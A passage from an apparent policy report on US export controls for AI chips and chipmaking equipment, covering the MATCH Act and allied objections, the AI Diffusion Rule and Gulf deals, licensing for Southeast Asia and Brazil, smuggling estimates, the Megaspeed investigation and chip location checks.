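The Senate version puts more weight on persuasion. It describes a diplomatic agreement, helped by "positive incentives", as the best way to align controls. Before extending US controls to an ally's equipment, officials would have to certify that they had exhausted diplomacy with that country and that further delay would materially harm American security.

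All three versions include a test of foreign availability, and the Senate's is the most exact. It covers the machines it names, and any other machine unless the listed countries, including China, can make enough comparable ones to meet 75% of their own demand. To be comparable, a machine must be good enough that a chipmaker elsewhere would be just as willing to buy it. The Senate bill and the first House bill apply the test to conditions on the date the law takes effect, so later Chinese progress would not by itself end a control. The substitute has no such cut-off, which makes it easier to drop controls that have stopped working.

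The substitute also addresses a concern of American toolmakers by specifying that the Act cannot be read as requiring US controls that have no equivalent effect on allied competitors. One tool it gives officials is removing existing exemptions for allied countries, which would undo the December 2024 bargain.

Congressional leaders put another version of the MATCH Act into the negotiated defence bill of 8 December. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, said it was softer than the original but would still ban the use of American technology in several critical tools that companies may now export to China (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

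A day earlier, the bill's place in the package had looked uncertain. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, had called the bill too broad and said it might slip to 2027. As of 9 December, the House had not yet voted on the defence bill but could that week.

### The case for the bill and the case against it

The sponsors' main argument, as in the payoff table, is that allied companies fill the orders American companies give up. The Dutch government already blocks ASML's best machines from going to China, and the bill is aimed mainly at the previous generation, called immersion machines. Baumgartner therefore overstates what is new in saying the bill would keep the world's most advanced chipmaking equipment out of China. But the sponsors have good reason to worry about immersion machines, because Chinese factories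 can use them to make fairly advanced chips by printing a layer in several passes.

The Dutch government objects to the US deciding what a Dutch company may sell. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in November the government called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners. Prime Minister Rob Jetten later called the bill "extremely ill-advised" and unnecessary given existing agreements, according to *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (ABC News, 2026). His trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, left for Washington on 9 December to lobby against it. The European Commission's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, likewise said that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation rather than impose them unilaterally.

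The Dutch objection is strongest on who decides. It is weaker on whether existing rules are enough, because case-by-case Dutch licensing is looser than a ban, and the Netherlands has not shown that the machines it still allows are harmless. The Dutch also have to consider China's reaction. Their 2025 dispute with Beijing over the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia showed how quickly China could hold back exports that European factories needed.

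Japan has similar interests. The bill could affect Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron, according to IO+. When Japan announced its controls in 2023, its trade minister said they were not aimed at any particular country, which let Tokyo cooperate without openly joining an American campaign. A public American deadline would make that position much harder to maintain.

ASML makes about a fifth of its revenue in China. The research firm Morningstar estimates that the MATCH Act puts €5 billion to €7 billion of sales at risk, while IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) gives a figure of up to $9 billion. Morningstar also thought demand was strong enough for ASML to sell most of the machines elsewhere, which makes the bill less threatening than these figures suggest, at least during the current boom. Servicing revenue is harder to replace because it depends on machines already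 in Chinese factories.

American toolmakers would gain from equal rules, but they could lose Chinese sales because the bill also tightens controls on American machines. They would be worst off if Washington applied the new rules promptly to them but slowly to ASML and Tokyo Electron.

The MATCH Act resembles both CoCom and the 1982 pipeline ban. It lets allies use their own laws, as CoCom did, but the Americans have written the list, and no ally can veto an addition. The Dutch decision of September 2024 shows that this kind of pressure can lead an ally to adopt a rule, but the Netherlands was adding two models to a list it had already accepted in principle. An almost complete ban, including on servicing, is a much bigger request.

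### What European law could do

The European Union (EU) has two laws that it could use if Congress passed the bill. The older is the blocking statute of 1996, which the EU adopted in response to American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. It bars European companies from complying with certain foreign laws and stops European courts from enforcing foreign judgments based on them. A company that suffers losses because of such a law can sue whoever caused the losses.

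The statute applies only to laws listed in its annex, which does not include the US chip controls. The Commission could add the MATCH Act unless the European Parliament or the member governments objected. ASML would then have to break either European or American law. It could ask the Commission for permission to comply with the Act on the grounds that disobeying would seriously damage its business, and it would have a strong case.

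SMIC might be able to use the statute as well. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about a German telephone company that had cancelled contracts with an Iranian bank subject to American sanctions. The court held that a customer can rely on the statute, and that the company may have to prove it had another reason for cancelling. If the MATCH Act were on the statute's list, SMIC could bring a similar case in a Dutch court over a cancelled service contract. The Commission probably does not intend the statute to be used to make ASML repair SMIC's machines.

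The statute could not make an American supplier ship anything. ASML couldn't build or repair DUV machines for long without light sources from Cymer, which is in California and indisputably under US jurisdiction. The statute also didn't keep large European companies, including Total and Maersk, in Iran after the EU added the renewed American sanctions to the statute's list in 2018. They left because they had more to lose in the United States.

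The newer law, the anti-coercion instrument of 2023, covers cases where a foreign government uses or threatens measures affecting trade or investment to make the EU or a member state change its policy. The MATCH Act fits this description unusually well, since it would impose controls on an ally's exports unless the ally's government changed its rules. The US government would answer that it is protecting its security, and the instrument requires the EU to consider whether the other country has a legitimate, internationally recognised concern.

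The Commission would normally have up to four months to examine the case. Member governments would then take about two more months to decide whether it was coercion. A finding of coercion requires the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing 65% of the EU's population. The EU would then have to seek talks before retaliating. Under the original 150-day deadline, the US controls could arrive before the EU had finished, but the 240 days in the House substitute would leave a little time for negotiation.

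If talks failed, the EU could impose tariffs, shut American companies out of public contracts or restrict services, investment and exports. ASML would still have no right to use American parts in China, so these measures would work only if they harmed the US enough to make Washington drop the controls. The most powerful measure would be restricting exports of ASML's machines to American chip factories, which have no other source for the best ones. But the threat would be hard to believe, because ASML would lose American sales as well as Chinese ones, and Washington could respond by cutting off its supply of light sources from Cymer.

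## How have the countries that buy AI chips responded?

Most countries that buy AI chips make neither the chips nor the machines used to make them, so they have less to withhold from Washington than the Dutch do. They can offer money, electricity and promises to keep chips away from China, or threaten to buy from Huawei instead. In January 2025 the US government set terms for all of them in the AI Diffusion Rule. It abandoned the rule four months later, and has since made deals with some buyers and placed extra requirements on others.

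### The AI Diffusion Rule

Earlier controls were meant to keep even small numbers of AI chips out of China. With the Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security turned to large clusters in other countries, where someone might train a leading model, steal one or pass the chips on. The bureau required a licence for advanced chips everywhere but relaxed the requirement for buyers it considered less risky.

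| Group | Members | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Allies | Ten EU members (Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden), the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand | Generally no licence, if the buyer certified that it would follow the rules |
| Middle group | More than 100 other countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Malaysia and the Gulf states | Limits on computing power |
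| Restricted | Macau and the D:5 countries | Presumption of denial, as before |

A company counted as allied only if its parent was also based in an allied country or the United States. In the middle group, small buyers needed no licence, larger ones shared a national quota, and a company that passed a security review could get a much higher limit of its own. BIS set all these limits in TPP, and the last column shows them in H100s, at 15,832 TPP each.

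| Limit for the middle group | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer, per year, without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| One country's quota, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| The same, if its government gave security assurances | Up to 1,580 million | 99,800 |
| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| One approved company in one country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

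Chips bought by approved companies did not count against the national quota, and neither did chips sent to manufacturers to build into servers. The quota therefore mainly limited buyers that BIS had not vetted, and gave them a reason to apply for approval. BIS set the company limits about a year behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

An American cloud company with approval to build worldwide also had to keep at least half its AI computing power in the United States. It could put no more than 25% outside the United States and the 18 allies, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. A company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s could install up to 70,000 in Malaysia.

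The rule also covered model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without repeating the training. BIS required a licence to send abroad the weights of closed models, whose developers keep them private, if training had taken at least 10^26 operations. A country that put its whole quota of H100s into one cluster could reach that total in about two months, assuming that the chips achieved 40% of their top 16-bit speed of 989.5 trillion operations per second:

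10^26 ÷ (49,900 × 989.5 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 5.06 million seconds, or 59 days

Under certain conditions, companies in the allied countries could receive controlled weights without a licence. Models with openly published weights needed no licence anywhere, and foreign customers could keep using closed models over the internet.

### Why the rule failed

Nvidia called the rule misguided on the day BIS announced it, and Oracle warned that it would hand most of the world market to Chinese competitors. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued in February 2025 that countries in the middle group would turn to China if they could not count on American chips. These companies all stood to lose sales, but their argument could hold even if few buyers reached the limits, because a government planning a ten-year computing programme might avoid a supplier whose quotas ran only to 2027.

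The European Commission objected that the rule divided the EU. Ten member states were on the list of allies and 17 were not, even though goods move freely among all 27. A Polish university could be limited by a quota that did not apply to a German one. India got the same default quota as Malta.

The rule's defenders could answer that few buyers would have noticed it, since a company could have bought $42 million to $51 million worth of H100s a year without a licence, at $25,000 to $30,000 a chip. That is a good answer for universities and most businesses, but not for the governments that were complaining, which wanted national AI industries.

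On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It said the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026, so for 18 months exporters relied on its promise not to enforce it.

### Deals with the Gulf states

President Trump visited the Gulf that same week. In Abu Dhabi, he and the Emirati president announced a data-centre campus that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts of power. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42 and the rest for American companies building there. In return, the UAE promised to fund data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the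 UAE, and to bring its technology security rules closer to American ones. In Saudi Arabia, Nvidia announced a first sale of 18,000 GB300s to Humain, a state-owned AI company.

Approvals took longer. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. In TPP, each authorisation came to:

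35,000 × 60,000 = 2,100 million

That was 2.7 times the quota that the Diffusion Rule would have given a whole country for three years. The rule set higher limits for approved companies, each of which could have held 1,582.5 million TPP in one country at the end of 2025 and 2,690 million from April 2026. If BIS had approved G42 under the rule, the company could have installed as many chips less than five months later. The 500,000 chips a year in the preliminary agreement would have far exceeded any of the rule's limits.

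### Bargaining or a published rule

A published rule should be easier to plan around than a signed deal. The Diffusion Rule gave approved companies a limit for each quarter until the end of 2026 and a single limit for 2027, whereas G42 and Humain waited six months after the announcements to learn how many chips they could buy. But companies could not rely on the rule's schedule, because the next administration dropped it. A signed deal may last longer, because the other government will complain if Washington breaks it.

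Bargaining gives Washington more leverage over a rich buyer than fixed quotas do. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment and sell its Chinese investments. Under the Diffusion Rule, a government could at most double its national quota by giving assurances, which was little to offer a country planning a 5-gigawatt campus. But negotiators can trade security for something else. Emirati money for American data centres helps the American economy but doesn't stop a chip in Abu Dhabi from reaching China. Bargaining also puts poorer countries at a disadvantage, whereas the rule would have given Kenya the same quota as Saudi Arabia.

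The US government's workload depends on how many countries want a deal. A few large agreements can cover hundreds of thousands of chips, but each needs attention from senior officials. The Diffusion Rule would have required many more licences and certificates, though BIS could have handled most of them routinely. Bargaining seems workable in the Gulf, where a few state-backed companies do most of the buying, but much less so in Southeast Asia, which has many private data centres and resellers.

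### The licence requirement for five countries

Washington went back to a published rule for Southeast Asia and Brazil. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS says these countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries, such as a neighbour that took over Malaysia's business, after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

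*Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) points out that BIS did not publish the evidence against each country, so it is hard for a government to know what it would have to fix to get off the list. Sales figures can also mislead. *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) cites 2025 statistics in which Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue, but only 1% of the chips were used there. Most went straight to other countries without entering Singapore, which is common in international trade and does not in itself suggest smuggling.

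The licence requirement does not apply to chips for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, if they meet reporting requirements. Google can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while the Malaysian conglomerate YTL and Japan's NTT each need one, although the Diffusion Rule had treated Japan as a trusted ally. The exemption keeps American computing power available in all five countries, but it favours American cloud companies over local ones, which governments that want their own AI industries are likely to resent.

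In the same rule, BIS threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and other penalties. It also said it could put the foreign companies involved on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them.

### How the five governments reacted

Singapore offered to help, although Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said it does not enforce other countries' export controls. He said it would act against companies using Singapore to get around them and could arrange American inspections. BIS had already inspected Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company under investigation, in June 2025. Wong expected the loss of transshipment business to be manageable and was more concerned about whether local users could get chips. Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026) reports that ministries were consulting affected companies and American officials. The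 two governments also agreed to work on "trusted access" for Singapore's users, which could lead to another bilateral arrangement.

Malaysia complied with the American rules but complained that it lacked the information to enforce them. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centres to follow the rules and said the government would notify all 117 approved projects once it had the details, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). On 1 December he asked Washington for a list of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips. "How do they expect us to enforce if we don't even know," he asked in parliament, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026).

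The request is reasonable, but Malaysia could collect much of this information itself. It has required permits for American AI chips leaving the country since July 2025, the same month Bloomberg reported that Washington was drafting restrictions on Malaysia and Thailand. *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) explains that the country still requires no licence to import the chips and does not make data centres disclose their end users. Malaysia should also be able to identify many of the buyers from the new American licence applications, if Washington is willing to share them.

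The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States, but rejected any rule that would stop Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips there for their own market. Neither condition appears in BIS's summary of the November rule, and Anwar was describing wider negotiations with Washington. His refusal makes economic sense because Chinese companies accounted for about RM38 billion of approved investment in Malaysia in the first nine months of 2026, compared with about RM60 billion for American companies.

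Brazil's government said it was assessing the rule's effects (*Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips*, Jornal de Brasília, 2026). Queiroz (*EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*, 2026) says the rule could affect a planned federal supercomputer and private data centres encouraged by Redata, a government incentive scheme. Souza (*Data center no Brasil*) uses a data centre for TikTok's owner, ByteDance, in the north-eastern state of Ceará to show why the US government wants to know who uses chips in Brazil. The remote-access control's exemption for recommender systems would probably cover choosing videos for TikTok users there, but not training a chatbot.

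In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had acquired about 2,300 Blackwell chips for use by INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up. The arrangement was legal at the time, but that many chips would now far exceed the remote-access threshold. The rule also affects Thailand's government, which had been hoping to attract data centres and which Huawei had approached as a possible customer.

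### What happened to investment in Malaysia

Malaysia offers the best early evidence of what the controls cost buyer countries, because it has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021. By industry estimates, it has 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, about half of which serves the Chinese market.

Lenders became nervous before BIS announced the rule. On 13 November, Teoh quoted banking executives as saying that about half of financing deals for upcoming data centres had stalled and that delays could last up to six months. Many expected Washington to tighten controls because of the Megaspeed affair. YTL Power, which runs data centres with Nvidia chips, lost an eighth of its market value that week. On 17 November, just after the announcement, shares in MN Holdings, which builds electrical infrastructure for data centres, fell by as much as 19.35% during the day,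 according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026).

The longer-term effect is harder to judge. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, quotes a property consultant who said that money had become "more selective" rather than leaving, and that projects that depend on Chinese customers were likely to struggle for funding. An unnamed source in Shanghai predicted that up to half of the capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia might never be built. This is one person's guess, and the same source said that operators had reserved electricity partly to lock in prices. Malaysia's 117 data centres have a combined maximum demand of about 23.5 gigawatts, almost 17 times the estimated capacity in use, so many of the plans were probably doubtful anyway. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) notes that the industry already faced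 questions over financing and returns.

Approvals had also slowed before the rule. Malaysia approved RM95.8 billion of data-centre investment in the first half of 2026, and RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion) including cloud computing in the first nine months. That leaves at most RM27.7 billion for the third quarter, down from an average of at least RM47.9 billion a quarter in the first half. A few large projects can change quarterly figures a lot, but anyone who attributes weak approvals in 2027 to the November rule will have to account for this earlier fall.

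### Do the rules push buyers towards Chinese chips?

American chip companies have warned since 2025 that buyers who face restrictions will turn to Huawei, whose Ascend processors are China's best-known alternative to Nvidia's. That would require Huawei to have enough chips to sell and foreign companies to be willing to use them, and there was little sign of either in 2025.

In May 2025 Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that the country would install 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips by 2026 as part of a national AI system. Her office withdrew the statement within a day, and Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia. A week earlier, BIS had warned that using Ascend chips could break American export rules, because Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology without a licence. Malaysian companies that bought Ascend chips to avoid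 American rules could therefore still have faced legal risk under them.

Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei had offered a few thousand of its older Ascend 910B chips to potential buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but had not completed any sales. Huawei offered only remote access to its CloudMatrix 384, a system in China that links 384 newer chips, because it had too few to export. By comparison, the US later authorised 35,000 GB300s for G42 alone.

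China does not seem to have had many chips to spare. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, most of them for Chinese customers. Between December 2025 and May 2026, exporters applied to sell 3.4 million American chips to China, which suggests that Chinese suppliers were far from meeting demand at home. Chinese companies also rented about half of Malaysia's data-centre capacity. Some may have preferred Nvidia's software, so renting abroad does not prove a shortage, but it is hard to reconcile with a large surplus.

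The November 2026 rule could still help Huawei win business abroad, through Chinese companies that rent chips there. If ByteDance can no longer rent enough Nvidia chips in Johor, the Malaysian state with the most data centres, it might pay a local operator to install Chinese ones. Anwar has said he will not bar Chinese investors. The rule took effect only weeks ago, so although lenders have had time to delay projects, operators have hardly had time to choose a new supplier and install its chips. Beijing could also send a few thousand chips to a country where it wants influence, even while Chinese companies are short of them. A large shift to Chinese chips would require Chinese factories to make far more than Chinese companies want to buy.

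## How well can the controls be enforced abroad?

Once a chip is abroad, BIS needs to know who really bought it, whether it is still where the buyer promised to keep it, and who is using it over a network. Identifying the buyer requires ownership records, and checking the location requires someone to count the machines. Only the data centre's own customer and billing records can reveal remote users, so a data centre can pass an inspection with every chip in place while renting them all to a company in Beijing.

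### What BIS has to work with

Congress gave BIS $191 million for the 2025 fiscal year and $235 million for 2026. In 2024 the agency had fewer than 600 staff to write rules, review licences and enforce controls for everything under the EAR, from machine tools to aircraft parts. About a dozen export control officers worked abroad, and one of them covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. BIS completed roughly 1,500 checks on foreign buyers of all kinds of goods in the 2023 fiscal year.

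Nvidia sells millions of data-centre chips a year. One customer, Megaspeed of Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 of them between 2023 and November 2025. They were worth $4.6 billion, almost 20 times BIS's 2026 budget. An officer who inspected two data centres a week would need more than a year to cover Malaysia's 117 approved projects, and would need the Malaysian government's consent to inspect them.

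BIS therefore relies on chip makers and sellers to screen customers. It helps that there are few of these companies, but each loses revenue when it turns a buyer away.

More staff would not settle disagreements within the government over how strictly to enforce the controls. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that his department and others had spent months urging action on Megaspeed while Commerce obstructed it, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

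### How many chips have reached China

Sales of smuggled chips go unreported, so researchers estimate them from court cases, trade statistics and gaps in the supply chain. The main estimates come from the Washington think tank CNAS (2025); the research group Epoch AI, in *Diversion and resale* (2026) and *Geopolitics of AI*; the investigative non-profit C4ADS (2026); and SemiAnalysis, whose figures Nanos and colleagues report. Some estimates are in H100-equivalents, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines as a chip's peak 8-bit speed divided by the H100's, so a GB300 counts as about 2.5.

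| Source | Period | Estimate | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4ADS | 2023 to 2025 | 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million | Trade and company records |
| CNAS | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, median 140,000 | A probability model based on known cases |
| Epoch AI, documented cases | To the end of 2025 | Nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents | Indictments and investigative reporting |
| Epoch AI, total | To the end of 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, median 660,000 | An estimate that allows for undetected smuggling |
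| Epoch AI, Malaysian route | 2024 and 2025 | More than $3 billion | Chinese import records compared with Malaysian export records |
| Nanos and colleagues | To late 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts | Chip shipments compared with known data centres, plus private sources |

The C4ADS figure is a minimum because it counts only shipments the group could trace. CNAS and Epoch AI have wide ranges because they have to guess how much smuggling has gone unnoticed. Epoch AI has 90% confidence in its range, and its median estimate would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. Even the cases Epoch AI documents include allegations that no court has tested.

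China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Legal trade could explain part of the gap. According to Nanos and colleagues, China records where goods were made, so a Malaysian-built server that arrived legally through another country could appear in China's figures but not in Malaysia's.

The same practice explains much of the gap SemiAnalysis found in trade data, where China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending. The gap shows that servers travel through third countries, but not that they contain banned chips. Prices are better evidence of banned chips, because servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, far more than ordinary servers. SemiAnalysis puts the suspicious trade in public statistics at $11 billion or more in 2026,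 and believes that even more chips reach China through the United States.

Its total is in units of electrical power. If an H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the figure converts as follows:

1,500,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.4 ≈ 1.07 million H100s

That is within Epoch AI's range, although SemiAnalysis's figure covers most of another year. Newer chips would mean fewer units but more computing power. Outsiders can't check the private data behind the total, so it deserves less weight than its precision suggests. But the methods differ enough that their rough agreement on hundreds of thousands of chips is persuasive.

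Prosecutors have brought some large cases. In March 2026 the US authorities charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling AI servers to China. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that a Bangkok company in that case received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers. Those servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. In Singapore the chief executive of Aperia, an early Nvidia partner, has pleaded not guilty to charges over an alleged smuggling operation. Grunewald notes that most such cases involve a little-known company ordering far more chips than its business seems to need, which a seller could notice without secret intelligence.

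### The chips TSMC made for Sophgo

In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B processor and found that TSMC had made the die, the piece of silicon that does the computing. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, had stopped supplying Huawei four years earlier. It alerted the American and Taiwanese governments and cut off Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching die. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei.

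The following month the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. In April, Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. It is well established that TSMC made dies that ended up in Huawei processors, but the claims that Sophgo ordered them on Huawei's behalf and that TSMC should have realised this are allegations.

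Huawei received more than 2.9 million of these dies, according to SemiAnalysis, which thinks Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without them. Each die has about a third of an H100's speed, so the dies were nominally equivalent to nearly a million H100s before packaging losses. One customer that got past TSMC's checks may therefore have given China more computing power than all smuggling through the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's median estimate.

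BIS responded in January 2025 with the due-diligence rule, which requires foundries to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled. A foundry could overcome the presumption if, for example, a trusted packaging company confirmed that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. A transistor count is much easier to verify than a designer's account of its customers. Morrison Foerster notes that the limits BIS put on the ways to overcome the presumption in November 2026 also apply to packaging companies. This kind of control is relatively easy to enforce because so few factories can make the chips.

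### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed bought Nvidia servers, installed them in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. This was generally legal before November 2026 if neither the owner of the chips nor its parent company was headquartered in China.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) gives the Justice and Commerce departments' account of the Megaspeed inquiry. Commerce opened it in 2024 after identifying possible diversion, and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected a site in Singapore with local police. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

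The main allegations have different amounts of evidence behind them.

| Allegation | Evidence | Reply or missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese interests controlled Megaspeed, so its purchases needed licences | Alibaba reportedly lent it money and took its Malaysian business as collateral; most directors were reportedly based in China | Loans and directors' addresses do not prove who owned the company |
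| Megaspeed sent chips to China | In a late-2025 audit, Nvidia found about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips; two of eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have the servers | Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling; Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all the chips |
| Nvidia interfered with the inquiry | Its top lawyer reportedly contacted Commerce officials after Singapore detained a Megaspeed executive | The Justice Department's statement alleged no wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials |

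The US has few people abroad to check where exported chips end up. "Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority", a 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security, said that a single US export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. It estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The wide range shows how uncertain the scale of smuggling is.

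Later that month, Bloomberg found loan documents that placed Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre tied to Alice Huang and Megaspeed, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). A company called Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged hardware, including a GB300 rack identified by its serial number, for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million). Jensen Huang had once called such racks, which can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, too big to smuggle.

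Gigabyte, which made the rack, said it was a licensed sample sent to Malaysia in late 2025, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026). How it reached China is unconfirmed. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) reports that Shuoyao describes its dealings with Megaspeed as "ordinary commercial cooperation". The documents are strong evidence that restricted chips reached Shanghai, but much weaker evidence that Megaspeed sent them.

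Jensen Huang's account of Megaspeed became more cautious within two days. Hanson (2026), in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*, compares his written statements. On 1 December Huang told two House committees that, "to the best of my knowledge", Megaspeed had diverted nothing to China. In his Senate statement for 3 December, he wrote, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China", which would still be true if investigators proved diversion.

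Huang acknowledged to the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" but said Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman and Feldman (2026), *Jensen Huang hearing*). Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve its records, and Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying repeatedly to the public and investors (Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A Republican senator is also seeking the letters that Commerce sent Nvidia, which would show what the company had been told and when (Gioino (2026), *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*).

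### Penalties, inspections and customer checks

President Trump promised "tremendous penalties" on 20 November, without details. The maximum civil penalty is already about twice the value of the transaction. Suppose a smuggler expects to make $20 million on a $100 million shipment and risks a $200 million penalty. The deal stops being worthwhile if the chance of paying exceeds 10%:

$20 million ÷ $200 million = 10%

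Doubling the penalty or halving the profit would lower that to 5%. But a shell company with no assets will never pay, however large the penalty. Larger penalties would mostly affect server makers, chip companies and banks, which have money to lose and can refuse suspicious customers.

Inspectors do not need to count every chip. If they choose *n* serial numbers at random and a share *s* of the chips is missing, the chance of finding at least one gap is:

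1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*

If 5% of the chips were missing, checking a sample of 50 would reveal a gap 92% of the time. If 1% were missing, the chance would fall to 39%, so sampling can catch large diversions but often misses small ones. A missing chip may also be in a warehouse rather than diverted, as Nvidia says some of Megaspeed's were, and a chip that is present during a check can be moved afterward. Repeated visits would help, but they need the host government's cooperation.

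Penalties and inspections do not reveal who is using chips remotely, so cloud companies would have to verify their customers' identities and owners, as banks do. ChinaTalk argues that without such checks the US government cannot know how China uses the chips. The November rule requires operators to do much of this for Chinese customers. Verification is harder when a customer resells computing time, because the operator sees only the reseller. Honest customers may also object to an American agency learning what they rent, and local privacy law may prevent operators from sharing the details.

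### Checking a chip's location

One way to meet the location requirement in the Chip Security Act, now part of the defence bill, uses the speed of light. A trusted server at a known address sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware. The signature shows which chip replied, and the delay limits how far away it can be. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the message has to travel both ways:

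maximum distance in kilometres = 300 × delay in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip that is supposed to be in Johor replies to a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it must be within 300 kilometres of that server. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 25 milliseconds. Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. Timing replies can therefore confirm that a chip is in roughly the right region, but not which building it is in.

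A location check works only if the key stays secret and the chip stays connected. If a chip doesn't respond, the cause could be smuggling, a power cut or an operator that keeps its network closed for good reasons, so someone would still have to investigate. Even a perfect location check would have found nothing wrong with the chips that Megaspeed rented to Alibaba from Malaysia.

The security objection to location checks is that any new function in a chip gives attackers another place to look for weaknesses. Designers can reduce this risk by using security features the chips already have and by keeping the location check separate from any function that can read data or switch the chip off. Nvidia announced optional location software of this kind in December 2025. Customers will accept an optional check more easily, but smugglers will not use it.

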